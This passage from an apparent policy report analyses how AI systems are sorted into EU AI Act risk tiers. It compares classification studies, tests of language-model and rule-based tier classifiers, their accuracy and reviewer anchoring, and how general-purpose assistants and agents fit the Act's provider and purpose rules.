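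Eight of the 21 unsettled cases depended on the meaning of "safety component". They included sea-ice maps for ships, a hearing aid that uses AI to reduce noise, and three products that predict when machinery needs maintenance. Hauer and colleagues point out that a maintenance product may be harmless while ordinary inspections continue, but that companies may drop those inspections as they come to trust the software. Six other cases depended on what "interaction" with a person means, and four on whether a product could endanger the power supply.

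The two teams studied different systems, but both had trouble with safety components, including tools that predict or detect wear. The draft's wording is therefore a more likely cause of the difficulty than either team's habits.

Hauer and colleagues classified 160 projects as high-risk (31 percent), 39 as subject only to transparency duties (8 percent) and 315 as low-risk (61 percent). They found no prohibited systems, which is unsurprising because people use the platform to advertise their own projects.

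### Why the high-risk shares differ

The appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risk Classification Database* (2024) combines the two collections, taking 106 systems from appliedAI's and the 535 that remained in Hauer and colleagues' before they set aside the unsettled cases. It classifies about 28 percent of the 641 systems as high-risk and 10 percent as unclear. These figures are not independent evidence, because the institute pooled the earlier classifications. The institute's *Risky Business or Safe Bets?* (2026) put 25 percent of 559 German startups in the high-risk tier.

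| Source | What it counted | Version of the law | High-risk share |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission, 2021 | Nothing; an assumption about all applications | Before legislators settled the list | 5–15% |
| Hub France IA, 2022 | Startups' main products, by their own judgement | Draft | 33–50% |
| appliedAI, 2023 | Systems in general business functions | Drafts | 18–58% |
| Hauer and colleagues, 2023 | German research and industry projects | April 2021 draft | 31% |
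| appliedAI Institute for Europe, 2026 | Startups, by their riskiest use | Final Act, before the 2026 changes | 25% |

Differences in their samples explain much of the gap between the two 2023 studies. Of the 160 high-risk projects that Hauer and colleagues found, 98 were medical devices. Without them, the high-risk share would be 62 of 416, or 15 percent, the top of the Commission's range. appliedAI left out systems specific to medicine but had a concentration of high-risk cases in human resources. Without that department, its confirmed high-risk share would be 10 of 96, or about 10 percent.

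Neither sample is representative of AI in Europe. *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* (2026) describes the German platform as focused on science and industry, not government. This may be why Hauer and colleagues found only two high-risk systems under law enforcement and one under migration, areas where the Act lists many uses.

The share classified as high-risk depends on whether one counts companies or AI uses, because a company may have several uses. If each use had a 7 percent chance of being high-risk, which is within the Commission's range, a company with four independent uses would have a 1 − 0.93⁴ chance, or about 25 percent, of having at least one high-risk use. The effect is smaller in practice because a company's uses tend to resemble each other, but a quarter of startups could still be high-risk while a much smaller share of applications is.

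The choice of draft also had some influence on the classifications. The critical infrastructure rule that appliedAI used includes "critical digital infrastructure", which Hauer and colleagues describe as a later amendment. That phrase created doubts about how to classify cybersecurity software that the original text would not have raised in the same way.

The two teams classified different systems, so these comparisons cannot show how often the teams would have disagreed about the same rule. The best evidence on that point comes from the independent answers of Hauer and the two colleagues who classified the projects.

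### What an "unclear" share measures

The share of systems marked unclear shows how often reviewers felt unable to decide, but it does not measure whether they agreed with each other. Two lawyers could confidently put the same system in different tiers without adding to that share, while ten lawyers who all marked a system unclear would add to it despite agreeing perfectly.

At least one of the three specialists was unsure about 139 of the 514 entries, but all three were unsure about only 3. For about 65 other entries, all three chose a definite tier but disagreed on which one. Counting only the "not sure" answers would miss these disagreements.

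The share of systems classified as unclear also depends on procedure. It was 40 percent in appliedAI's study and 4 percent in the 535 entries from Hauer and colleagues, who had removed poor descriptions and talked through their doubts. If they had kept the 70 descriptions they dropped during the meetings and counted them as unclear, the share would have been 15 percent. appliedAI acknowledges that more information might have resolved some of its unclear cases.

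An unclear share does indicate how much room there is for disagreement once people have to choose. appliedAI assumed that companies in doubt would pick the high-risk tier, while the EU institutions expected most of the unclear cases to be low-risk. Suppose two readers agree on the 64 clear systems:

- if one always resolves doubt upward and the other always downward, they agree on 64 of 106 systems, or 60 percent
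- if both decide each unclear case by tossing a coin, they agree on about 80 percent, with a kappa of 0.59
- if both resolve every doubt in the same way, they agree on all 106.

appliedAI published one label for each system, so its data cannot show which of these is closest to the truth. It put the question of whether different people would agree to the EU institutions instead.

### Answers that later changed

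Both teams classified their systems before the Article 6(3) exemption became law. The exemption could not have changed much for the projects that Hauer and colleagues classified. Only 25 of their 160 high-risk projects came from the Annex III list, so exempting all 25 would have lowered the high-risk share only from 31 to 26 percent. The exemption could matter more for appliedAI's systems, since 30 of the 42 unclear ones fell under Annex III.

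Some answers that looked clear in 2023 have also changed. Of the five high-risk systems that appliedAI describes in detail, at least two would probably get a lower tier today. One detects cyberattacks on an energy organisation. appliedAI treated it as a safety component of critical infrastructure, but the final Act's recitals exclude components that serve only cybersecurity. Another verifies a financial firm's callers by their voices. appliedAI rated it as biometric identification, but the final list of high-risk uses excludes such verification.

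By contrast, software that builds personality profiles from applicants' video interviews is still high-risk.

Because the database keeps the 2023 labels, a developer who used it to score a classification tool would mark some correct answers as wrong. A provider can still use the database to find similar systems and the provisions to check.

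## Tests of automated classifiers

A user can describe a system in ordinary language and ask a large language model for its tier instead of filling in a questionnaire. The model, rather than the user, then has to determine whether something is a "safety component" or a "preparatory task". Researchers have tested such classifiers on hundreds of systems at a time, but in most of these tests the reference labels came from the classifier's developer, another language model or reviewers who had already seen the classifier's output.

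### How a language model assigns a tier

A typical classifier gives the model a description of the system, the relevant law, and instructions that list the tiers and the criteria for each. The model returns a label with its reasons.

The prompt can include the whole Act or only selected passages. In the second design, called retrieval-augmented generation, a search program compares the system's description with each article of the Act and adds the closest matches to the prompt. This keeps the prompt short, but if the search misses the relevant line of Annex III, the model must classify the system without it.

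Designs also differ in how they handle missing facts. Some let the model answer "uncertain" and name the information it lacks, while others make it supply the missing facts itself. In *ExploreGen*, Herdel, Šćepanović and colleagues (2024) told GPT-4 to act as an experienced judge and to expand each short description into a hypothetical system before classifying it. The tier could therefore depend on details GPT-4 invented.

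A model given only a sales brochure is in the same position as the product manager with the shift-planning software. If the brochure leaves out the attendance records, "minimal risk" is a reasonable classification of the system as described, but the description is wrong.

### The German startup study

The appliedAI Institute for Europe ran the largest test on real products for its 2026 study of 628 German startups. A version of GPT-4o with web search read each startup's website and described its AI use cases, 2,451 in all. The descriptions covered eight points, including intended purpose, sector, autonomy, types of data and impact on individuals.

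Five models then classified every use case separately: GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek Reasoner, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinker and Mistral Large. They could choose from seven labels: prohibited, high-risk under Annex I, high-risk under Annex III, high-risk with transparency duties, transparency duties only, low-risk and uncertain. Each use case received the label with the most votes, and ties went to the lower tier.

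Two experienced reviewers independently checked the results. If both accepted the machine's label, it became final. Otherwise they discussed the case and chose the label they found most reasonable. Each startup received the tier of its riskiest use.

The reviewers could not settle 69 startups. For the other 559, the institute compared the machine's labels with the final ones:

| Final label | Machine: high-risk | Machine: transparency duties only | Machine: low-risk | Total |
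|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk | 142 | 0 | 0 | 142 |
| Transparency duties only | 6 | 140 | 1 | 147 |
| Low-risk | 49 | 2 | 219 | 270 |
| Total | 197 | 142 | 220 | 559 |

The classifier and the reviewers agreed on 501 startups, for a reported accuracy of 89.6 percent. The classifier missed none of the 142 high-risk startups, but 55 of the 197 it flagged as high-risk (28 percent) were not. Without the reviewers, the study's estimate of the high-risk share would have been 35 percent instead of 25.

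Classifying each startup by its riskiest use probably explains many of these false alarms. The average startup had about four use cases, and one wrong flag was enough to move it into the high-risk tier. If the models wrongly flagged 3.6 percent of harmless uses, and these errors were independent, they would wrongly flag about 13 percent of the startups that are not high-risk, which is the rate in the table.

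The same method can hide missed high-risk uses. A startup with two such uses counts as correctly classified if the models flag only one of them, or even if they miss both and wrongly flag a third, harmless use. So the models may have missed some high-risk uses even though they flagged every high-risk startup.

The voting rule could also have caused misses, because it splits the high-risk vote among three labels. If two models call a use low-risk and the other three each choose a different high-risk label, low-risk wins, although most of the models consider the use high-risk. The institute's tie rule, which it calls conservative, chooses the lower tier. This is cautious about imposing duties but not about missing high-risk uses. A safer rule would add up all the high-risk votes and send close results to a person.

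### How far to trust the 89.6 percent

The reviewers saw the machine's label and a detailed justification for it before they judged. People tend to stay close to the first answer they see, which psychologists call anchoring. A reviewer who would otherwise have chosen another tier may accept a label because it looks well argued, and each such label counts as correct.

The reviewers changed the automated label for 58 startups and lowered the tier in 57 of these cases. They moved one startup up, from low-risk to transparency duties, and none into the high-risk tier. Perhaps the models were so cautious that they missed no high-risk startups. But reviewers who save effort will also find more false alarms than misses, because checking a "high-risk" label only requires reading the provision that the model cites, while checking a "low-risk" label requires searching for a provision that it may have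 overlooked.

The institute could have separated the two explanations by asking the reviewers to classify a random sample without seeing the machine's labels. It says it decided against stronger methods because it wanted an exploratory overview, which is a fair reason. Without such a check, though, the zero in the table is weak evidence that the tool misses nothing.

Leaving out the 69 unsettled startups also affects the figure. One of them sells software that predicts how lithium-ion batteries will behave. The software could be high-risk if it performs a safety function in critical infrastructure or in a regulated product, but the website did not make clear whether it does. If all 69 count as failures, accuracy falls to 501 of 628, or 79.8 percent, though this is harsh because the reviewers could not classify these startups either. If the models had marked all 69 as uncertain, and that counted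 as correct, accuracy would be 90.8 percent.

The institute also tuned the tool on the startups it used for the test. When the models kept misclassifying a certain type of use, the team refined the prompt. A tool usually does worse on new cases than on the cases its makers used to improve it.

The largest omission is the Article 6(3) exemption, which neither the models nor the reviewers applied because the institute considered the guidance insufficient at the time. Nobody had to decide whether a task was "narrow" or "preparatory", so the accuracy figure doesn't measure how well the tool would apply those terms. Some of the 142 high-risk startups may also qualify for the exemption.

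All five models are now old. Current ones would probably follow the instructions better, but they still couldn't extract information that a website doesn't include.

### Earlier studies with GPT-4

Two 2024 studies by overlapping teams at Nokia Bell Labs introduced much of this method. In both, GPT-4 generated 138 uses of a technology and then classified them under the AI Act.

In *Good Intentions, Risky Inventions* (2024), Constantinides, Bogucka and colleagues studied 138 uses of mobile and wearable devices. GPT-4 rated 80 of them as high-risk. Two experts in the technology, a legal and compliance expert, and nine people with legal backgrounds checked the results and put the method's accuracy at over 85 percent.

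Herdel and colleagues had GPT-4 classify uses of facial recognition. It rated 10 as prohibited, 66 as high-risk and 62 as limited or low-risk. Three compliance experts then saw each label with its justification and could correct it. The label that at least two experts supported became the reference label, which GPT-4 matched 94.5 percent of the time (kappa 0.92).

The experts agreed with each other much less, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.49. Herdel and colleagues suggest that the task is difficult and that the experts "might have defaulted" to the labels they saw. The scoring rule also favoured GPT-4, because one expert's objection could not overturn a label. If each expert had independently rejected 15 percent of the labels, at least two would have rejected the same label only about 6 percent of the time, and GPT-4 would have scored about 94 percent.

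Their disagreements resemble those in Delft. GPT-4 rated software that identifies suspects in recorded video as high-risk. Two experts wanted to prohibit it because of privacy, while the third wanted a lower tier because the police need evidence. The ban that GPT-4 considered covers only real-time identification, so GPT-4's label had a better legal basis than any of the three corrections, but the scoring rule still counted it as an error.

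In one of the survey's attention checks, the researchers labeled a prohibited use "low risk" and added a false justification in the style of the Act. Participants had to pass only two of three checks, so someone who accepted the false label could stay in the study. With twenty such labels instead of one, the researchers could have measured anchoring directly by estimating how often the experts accepted a wrong label.

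### Scenarios written to fit a tier

Davvetas, Papademas and colleagues (2026), in *AI Act Evaluation Benchmark*, avoided anchored reviewers by giving a language model the legal text for one tier and asking it to invent systems that belong there. They used the tier in the request as the reference label for each of the 339 resulting scenarios.

In a demonstration of the benchmark, Mistral Small 3.2, a medium-sized model, classified the scenarios with the help of retrieved articles. Precision is the share of systems assigned to a tier that actually belong in it, and recall is the share of systems belonging in a tier that the classifier correctly identifies. The F1 score combines the two.

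| Tier | Scenarios | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 99 | 0.29 | 0.97 | 0.45 |
| Limited | 84 | 0.88 | 0.51 | 0.65 |
| High-risk | 86 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Prohibited | 70 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.87 |

The classifier correctly labeled only about 29 of the 99 minimal-risk systems. It seems to have put nearly all the others in the limited tier, where about half of its labels were wrong. Overall, it labeled 71 percent of systems correctly.

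Part of this failure comes from the benchmark's definitions. Davvetas and colleagues describe limited-risk systems as ones that operate in or near critical domains but do no significant harm, or whose harm the provider can reduce. The Act has no such test, and its transparency duties depend on concrete features, such as whether a system talks to people or generates images. The researchers also base the tier partly on Article 10, whose data requirements apply to high-risk systems. The prompt added to the problem by asking the model to weigh privacy, potential misuse, civil liberties and security needs. Few systems raise none of these concerns, so it is unsurprising that the model rarely chose "minimal". The Delft decision tree caused a similar problem by opening with a question about harm.

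The good scores in the upper tiers probably overstate how well the classifiers would perform in real use. The scenarios come from the text of the Act, so they often repeat its vocabulary, and a classifier can find the tier by matching words. One prohibited scenario describes a "subconscious influence engine" that nudges shoppers "without their conscious awareness", whereas a company selling such a product would describe it as personalised in-store audio.

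Some labels are doubtful too. A system that manipulates social media content to influence how people vote is labelled high-risk, although the researchers concede it could be a prohibited practice. They present their results as a demonstration and say that legal experts still need to validate the scenarios.

### Rule engines and hybrid tools

A symbolic tool applies rules that a person has written. In *T-Norm Operators for EU AI Act Compliance Classification*, Laabs (2026) tested one with 14 rules on 1,035 descriptions. Each rule has a set of conditions, and each condition gets a score between 0 and 1 for how certain it is that the condition holds. A rule applies if the combined score of its conditions is above 0.5.

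The result can depend on how the engine combines the scores. One example is a traffic management system with an emergency override, which Laabs considers high-risk. It scores 0.93 for critical infrastructure, 0.88 for being a safety component and 0.61 for deciding autonomously.

| Formula | Score in the example | Tier in the example | Accuracy: clear cases | Marginal cases | Borderline cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
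| Łukasiewicz: add the scores and subtract 2 | 0.42 | Minimal risk | 96.3% | 56.9% | 25% |
| Product: multiply the scores | 0.499 | Minimal risk | 99.5% | 56.9% | 35% |
| Gödel: take the lowest score | 0.61 | High-risk | 100% | 54.5% | 85% |

With the product formula, raising the autonomy score from 0.61 to 0.62 would make the system high-risk. Two people are unlikely to agree on such a score to the second decimal place.

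The engine's overall accuracy was between 78.5 and 84.5 percent, depending on the formula, but 630 of the 1,035 descriptions were clear cases that served as a basic check. The engine was right on little more than half of the 325 marginal cases. Laabs assigned the reference labels without independent legal review, so the figures measure how well the engine matches its author's judgement.

Nearly all the errors were under-classifications, the opposite of the pattern in the startup study. Laabs traces most of them to systems where a person makes the final decision, and concludes that the rules are incomplete. The employment rule, for example, requires an "automated decision", a condition absent from the European Commission's draft guidelines because human involvement does not take a system off the Annex III list. If a CV-ranking program scores 1 for employment, 1 for recruitment and 0.3 for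 automated decision, all three formulas give 0.3 and the engine wrongly rates it as minimal risk, as it would any other recruitment tool with a human decision-maker.

Hybrid tools let a language model read the description and leave the legal logic to fixed rules. In *ContextLens*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) had models answer the questions in the Future of Life Institute's compliance checker and then followed the checker's branches automatically. On 600 invented AI Act cases, this raised GPT-5's accuracy from 75 to 86 percent and that of the much smaller GPT-4o mini from 71 to 88 percent. Seven of the eight models scored between 85 and 89 percent with the hybrid method, compared with 59 to 85 percent when they had to give the result directly.

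This is good evidence that smaller questions help weaker models and make the choice of model less important. It is weaker evidence about tiers, because the possible results were "permitted", "prohibited" and "not applicable", and both a high-risk system and a spam filter would count as "permitted". A tool built this way also has the checker's faults, including its outdated list of prohibited practices.

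Li and colleagues also report that 98 to 100 percent of the AI Act cases lacked relevant facts, with more than five open points each. These figures probably overstate the problem, because they counted every answer of "none of the above" as a missing fact. For a spam filter, "none of the above" is the correct answer to a question about sensitive uses.

The method did worse on data protection law, where it lowered the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash from 92 to 83 percent. In one case, Microsoft had told users about changes to its privacy policy. The description did not mention a legal basis for using their data, so the rules returned "prohibited", although the reference label was "permitted". The Canadian questionnaire does the opposite and scores an unknown risk as low. Designers of a hybrid tool have to choose how it treats missing facts, and that choice can decide the result.

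Trinity College Dublin's *EU AI Act's High-Risk & Prohibited AI Use Cases* describes a more modest use for a language model. The team plans to turn the examples in the Commission's guidelines into a searchable database, and the model would find the examples most similar to a user's description. The user could then see how the Commission treated a comparable system and judge whether the differences matter.

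### Current models and repeated runs

Tests of newer models mostly ask them questions about the Act instead of having them classify systems. Virgolin, Haszprunar and Regenold (2026), in *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?*, put 110 open questions to eight systems, including five assistants that companies and a university had built for regulatory work. An answer counted as fully correct if it contained every point on an expert's checklist. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reached about 89 percent, both with web search and with retrieved passages. The specialised assistants ranged from 63 to 90 percent, so a specialised tool does not necessarily outperform a general model.

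The systems failed most often on a question about the Article 6(3) exemption. The question asked whether a system that structures or deduplicates information for an Annex III use is high-risk. The checklist required a clear "no", and the systems failed in 45 of 48 judgements, typically because they answered "not necessarily". A question about detecting patterns in decisions produced almost the same result.

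The better answer to both questions is "not necessarily", because a listed system that profiles people is high-risk even if it only does preparatory work, and removing near-duplicates can involve a judgement about evidence. Virgolin and colleagues concede that these failures may partly reflect the annotator's preference for decisive answers. Tuning an assistant to this checklist would make it grant the exemption too readily.

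The researchers also tested whether the systems would stick to a correct answer under pressure. After a long conversation, a simulated user objected that the answer might contain hallucinations (invented facts). With web search, GPT-5.5 fell from 89 to 85 percent, while one weaker system improved. This is mildly reassuring, but a provider who wants a low tier would push harder and consistently toward that tier.

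Repeating a question tests a classifier's reliability. In *TESSA*, Sillberg, Kemell and colleagues (2026) put 100 questions about the Act, three times each, to ChatGPT and to TESSA, a version of ChatGPT customised for small businesses. Each system gave stable answers to 98 of the 100 questions.

The answers were correct less often than they were stable. In a preliminary review assisted by a language model, 90 percent of TESSA's answers and 83 percent of ChatGPT's fully matched the expected ones. A lawyer then checked the results and lowered these figures to 71 and 70 percent. Most of the remaining answers were incomplete rather than wrong. The lawyer's review also removed nearly all of TESSA's advantage, which is a reason not to let one language model grade another.

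Models' answers are less stable on hard questions. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (2025) tested leading models on 500 difficult legal questions, 20 times each, with the text unchanged and the settings as predictable as possible. The models sometimes decided the same question for one party and sometimes for the other. TESSA's questions were closer to what a small business would ask an adviser, which may explain the difference. Answers about borderline systems are therefore probably less stable than the 98 percent suggests.

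Changing the wording adds further variation. *JudgeSense* (2026) tested 25 models that evaluate texts by giving them the same instruction in two wordings. Rewording lowered agreement on all four tasks, even after the researchers allowed for the models' ordinary variation between runs. The least stable task used an ordered scale, which resembles a set of risk tiers. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) tested two models on ten questions and found that a new wording could reverse the majority verdict, and that inconsistency grew most on questions that were already borderline.

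A provider can exploit this variation by running the classifier several times and keeping only the lowest tier. If a classifier rates a borderline system as high-risk in 70 percent of runs, a provider who runs it five times has an 83 percent chance of getting a lower tier at least once. A careful provider would record every run and treat disagreement between runs as a reason to ask a lawyer.

### What 90 percent accuracy means when few systems are high-risk

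An accuracy figure from one collection of systems may not hold for another with a different share of high-risk systems. If an authority screens 1,000 systems, of which 100 are high-risk, with a tool that correctly classifies 90 percent of the high-risk systems and 90 percent of the others, the tool will flag 90 high-risk systems correctly and 90 other systems wrongly.

| | Flagged as high-risk | Not flagged | Total |
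|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Not high-risk | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 180 | 820 | 1,000 |

Half of the 180 flagged systems are false alarms, and the tool misses 10 high-risk systems. Its kappa against the correct labels is 0.59, which is lower than a reader might expect from "90 percent accurate".

If 250 of 1,000 systems were high-risk, a tool that flags 90% of high-risk systems and 10% of the others would flag 225 correctly and 75 wrongly, so three in four flags would be correct. If only 50 were high-risk, the same tool would flag 45 correctly and 95 wrongly, so only about one in three flags would be correct.

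The same adjustment applies to the startup study, where a quarter of the companies were high-risk and the tool wrongly flagged 13 percent of the others. At that error rate, if 100 of 1,000 systems were high-risk, the tool would produce about 119 false alarms. More than half of its flags would be wrong even if it caught all 100 high-risk systems.

### Human review and the answer "uncertain"

If people have to check a classifier's answers for errors, the classifier may not save any work. *Evaluating LLM Capabilities for Commodity Classification*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, describes a test of a similar task in US export control, where officials assign each product to a category that determines the rules for selling it abroad. Researchers gave example products to Claude Opus 4.8, which combined different parts of the regulations and identified an AI accelerator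 board from a photograph. The test was qualitative and produced no error rate.

IAPS argues that officials cannot accept errors in this task, and that checking a classification takes as much effort as making one. A model would then save labour only if it were at least as reliable as a licensing officer and could work unchecked. The researchers also noticed that the model sometimes picked up on hints, such as a product description that gave the exact values in the rule. They recommend testing with real datasheets and unusual products, since officials rarely need help with routine ones. Both points apply to AI Act benchmarks whose scenarios borrow the Act's wording.

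The claim about effort is only partly true for risk tiers. If a model labels a system high-risk because it ranks job applicants, a reviewer can confirm that quickly. But confirming that a system is not high-risk takes almost as much work as classifying it from scratch, because the reviewer has to rule out every listed product law and every listed use.

In the example with 1,000 systems, a reviewer who uses the tool for triage and checks only the 180 flagged systems can remove all 90 false alarms but will find none of the 10 misses, which are among the 820 systems that the tool cleared (about one in every 82). This kind of review therefore helps providers but leaves the people assessed by the missed systems unprotected.

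Allowing the tool to answer "uncertain" can help reviewers find some of the misses. Suppose it gives that answer for 150 of the 1,000 systems, including 8 of the 10 it would have missed and 60 of the 90 it would have wrongly flagged. If reviewers settle all 150 cases correctly, 2 misses and 30 false alarms remain. A random selection of 150 systems would include only one or two of the misses.

So the option is useful only if the tool reports uncertainty mainly where its judgement is likely to be wrong, and the evidence on this is mixed. In Li and colleagues' test on one article of EU data protection law, GPT-4o mini had reported a missing fact in 69 percent of its incorrect judgements and 40 percent of its correct ones, so these reports were some indication of error. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 74 and 75 percent, so the reports did not help identify errors. Their tool also reported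 missing facts in nearly every case on the AI Act, which would not help reviewers decide which cases to check first.

Human reviewers can't always resolve the uncertainty either. The appliedAI Institute for Europe's reviewers could not classify 69 startups, because they had only public descriptions or because the tier depended on how a customer would use the product. In the institute's tool, each model's output included a field listing the further information needed. This is more useful than "uncertain" alone, because an authority can ask for the missing information and a provider can often supply it.

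These results make full automation hard to justify when the label decides which duties apply. The best figures come from tests with anchored reviewers or artificial scenarios, and none of the classifiers has a well-measured miss rate on real systems. Using them for triage is easier to justify, particularly for an authority that could not otherwise look at thousands of systems, provided it also checks some of the systems the tool has cleared.

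Such a check can be small. If reviewers classified a random sample of 200 of the 820 cleared systems without seeing the machine's label, the sample would have about a 94 percent chance of containing at least one of the 10 misses.

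## General-purpose models and systems with many uses

Most of the systems in these experiments and tests had one stated use, such as filtering spam or predicting drug interactions. A general assistant such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini can write an advert, rank job applicants or explain a benefit claim, depending on what the user asks for. The AI Act bases the risk tier mainly on the purpose the provider intends. Most of a classification questionnaire therefore depends on a question about intended purpose, which the provider of a general assistant has no obvious way to answer.

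### One assistant in three jobs

Suppose a company sells an office assistant, built on a large language model, to businesses and public bodies. Every customer gets the same software, and only the users' requests and the documents they paste in differ.

| User and request | Use on the Annex III list? | Tier |
|---|---|---|
| Shoe retailer's marketing team: write a product description | No | Transparency duties only |
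| The retailer's personnel department: rank 50 applicants for a warehouse job | Yes, recruitment | High-risk |
| Benefits official: find the rules for part-time workers | Yes, if it forms part of assessing a claim | Probably exempt as a preparatory task |
| Benefits official: recommend whether to grant a claim | Yes, eligibility for benefits | High-risk |
| Charity adviser: assess the same claim for the claimant | No, unless the charity acts for an authority | Transparency duties only |

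The transparency duties for marketing text fall almost entirely on the assistant's provider. According to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission opens consultation on draft guidelines for AI transparency obligations*, deployers must disclose deep fakes and AI-generated publications on matters of public interest, and a description of a boot falls into neither category. When the personnel department uses the assistant to rank applicants by how well they would do the job, the assistant profiles them, so the Article 6(3) exemption does not apply.

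The listed use on benefits covers public authorities and anyone acting on their behalf, which the European Commission takes to include private bodies that do outsourced work for an authority. The official and the charity adviser could therefore enter the same request and the same claim, and their uses could still fall into different tiers. Someone who saw only the software and the request could not tell the two uses apart.

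The appliedAI Institute for Europe repeatedly ran into this problem in its study of German startups. Software that analyses documents may be high-risk in human resources and low-risk in marketing, and software that predicts when machines need maintenance may be low-risk in a factory but high-risk in a wind turbine. The institute concludes that a use case may not always have one intended purpose, and asks the Commission for guidance on products that have several.

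### What the startup data show

The institute also looked separately at 111 startups that build generative AI products. Subtracting them from the 559 startups it could classify gives the right-hand column:

| Tier | Generative AI startups | Other startups |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk | 14 (12.6%) | 128 (28.6%) |
| Transparency duties only | 66 (59.5%) | 81 (18.1%) |
| Low-risk | 31 (27.9%) | 239 (53.3%) |
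| Total | 111 | 448 |

The share with transparency duties is large because a classifier can recognise a chatbot or an image generator without knowing what customers will use it for.

The 12.6 percent figure is less certain. The institute relied on company websites, and a company that markets a general productivity tool may not mention any listed use on its site. The institute also finished the study before May 2026, when the Commission published draft guidelines that treat some broadly marketed products as high-risk. If 20 of the other 97 generative AI startups sold such products, the high-risk share would rise to 34 of 111, or 31 percent.

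These figures count companies, so they do not show how often people use a general assistant for a listed purpose. Counting conversations by topic would not show this either, because a count of conversations about CVs would include both applicants improving their own CVs and recruiters comparing candidates' CVs, and only the recruiters' use is on the list.

### High-risk unless the provider excludes it

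In its draft guidelines, the European Commission by default treats high-risk uses as part of a system's intended purpose if the provider's materials present the system as broadly applicable and do not consistently limit its use or exclude those high-risk uses. The system is then high-risk, in particular if such uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable given its capabilities.

That condition excludes few general assistants, since a capable one can attempt almost any listed task that consists of reading and writing text. The tier also does not depend on actual use, so the office assistant could be high-risk before anyone has used it to rank an applicant.

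The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reads the rule as a presumption that broadly marketed systems have high-risk purposes, and warns that providers may find it hard to rebut. Many providers advertise their products for recruitment, legal research and public-sector decisions.

The default is hard to reconcile with the Act's definitions. The Act calls a use that the provider does not intend but could foresee "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which lies outside the intended purpose, but the Commission now treats foreseeability as a sign of what the provider intended. The best defence of this reading is that a company advertising a product for every kind of office work has stated a very broad purpose, and foreseeability only helps to show what that purpose covers. A provider whose terms forbid using the product for recruitment could reply that recruiters who use it that way are misusing it.

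A provider cannot rely on excluding a use if its other materials contradict the exclusion. William Fry tells providers of general-purpose systems and workplace "copilots" that excluding a use in the contract will not protect them unless they back it up in practice. The Commission's draft requires providers to describe limits clearly and consistently, but does not expressly require them to block the excluded uses. A provider could still program its assistant to refuse requests to rank applicants, which would make the exclusion more credible.

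Two reviewers could easily disagree about a product if its terms of service forbid using it for recruitment, but its help pages explain how to summarise job applications and a salesperson once demonstrated it ranking candidates in a webinar. One might conclude that the company clearly excludes recruitment, despite two lapses, and the other that it promotes the product to recruiters. A questionnaire with one box for "intended purpose" would hide this conflict. Asking whether any advert, help page or demonstration shows the product assessing individual people would reveal it.

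### When the customer becomes the provider

A customer may use the assistant for a purpose its provider has excluded. Under Article 25 of the Act, a deployer who changes the purpose of a general-purpose system so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. The shoe retailer would then have to meet the high-risk requirements for software it cannot inspect.

DLA Piper also sets out the view that the user of a general-purpose system defines its purpose, because the user decides what to do with it. If that were always true, the assistant's provider would never have to treat it as high-risk. The Commission's default rule limits this view, so the retailer's position depends on materials that another company wrote:

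| What the assistant's provider does | Tier of the assistant as sold | Role of a retailer that ranks applicants with it |
|---|---|---|
| Advertises it for recruitment | High-risk | Deployer |
| Presents it as suitable for any office task, with no exclusions | High-risk, on the Commission's reading | Deployer |
| Excludes recruitment in the terms of service but promotes it elsewhere | High-risk, on the Commission's reading | Deployer |
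| Excludes all high-risk uses consistently in every document | Not high-risk | Provider of a high-risk system |

According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, which includes the 2026 amendments, the original provider must normally give the new provider enough technical documentation to assess compliance, disclose the system's known limitations and ways it fails, and allow targeted access for testing. These duties don't apply if the original provider clearly specified that nobody should turn the system into a high-risk one.

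A clear exclusion therefore keeps the assistant out of the high-risk tier and frees its provider from having to help a customer who ignores the exclusion. This is arguably fair, since a company that forbids a use should not have to support it, and the retailer can buy a product made for recruitment instead. But that argument assumes that someone at the retailer makes a deliberate choice, and a personnel officer who pastes CVs into the assistant has probably never heard of Article 25 and has nothing to prompt them to open a classification questionnaire.

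It is also unclear how much use amounts to changing the purpose. It might be enough for the officer to rank applicants once, or the department might have to do it for every vacancy. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which could settle the point.

Many products involve more than two companies. Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, distinguishes model providers, fine-tuners (who train a model further for a particular purpose), integrators (who build it into a product), and deployers. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), by CERRE, a Brussels think tank on regulation, argues that real supply chains are often far more complex and changeable than the roles in the Act.

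Some companies in the AI supply chain have no duties as model providers. The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that not every modification or fine-tuning creates a new model. A consultancy that lightly fine-tunes a model on past hiring decisions might have no duties for the model, but it would still be the provider of a high-risk system if it sold the result as a tool for ranking applicants.

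### Agents that choose their own subtasks

An AI agent chooses and carries out the steps of a task itself, using tools such as email or a web browser. The European Commission extends its rule on systems with several parts to agents that work together. If their combined actions serve an intended high-risk purpose, the whole arrangement is high-risk. A company cannot avoid the high-risk tier by having one agent extract skills from CVs, another score them and a third send the invitations.

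This rule works well when someone has designed the chain of agents for recruitment, but it is less useful for a general office agent. Suppose a manager at the retailer tells one to fill the warehouse vacancy. The agent writes an advert, collects the applications, ranks them and invites five people to interviews. The manager never asked for a ranking, but filling a vacancy involves selecting someone, so it is reasonable to say the manager used the agent for recruitment.

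Another manager tells the agent to tidy an inbox that contains 30 job applications, and the agent moves the most promising ones to the top. Nobody intended to use it for recruitment, yet the manager may never read the applications at the bottom. A lawyer could argue that the system is not high-risk because no one gave it a listed purpose, or that it is high-risk because the provider advertised it for all office work and could foresee that some inboxes would contain applications.

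Classifying an agent is even harder because the provider has to do it before selling the agent, when it has not yet planned any of its tasks. Asking whether a general agent could ever perform a listed use helps little, because the answer is nearly always yes. If an agent handled 200 requests a day, and each had an independent 0.5 percent chance of leading to a listed use, the agent would perform a listed use on 63 percent of days.

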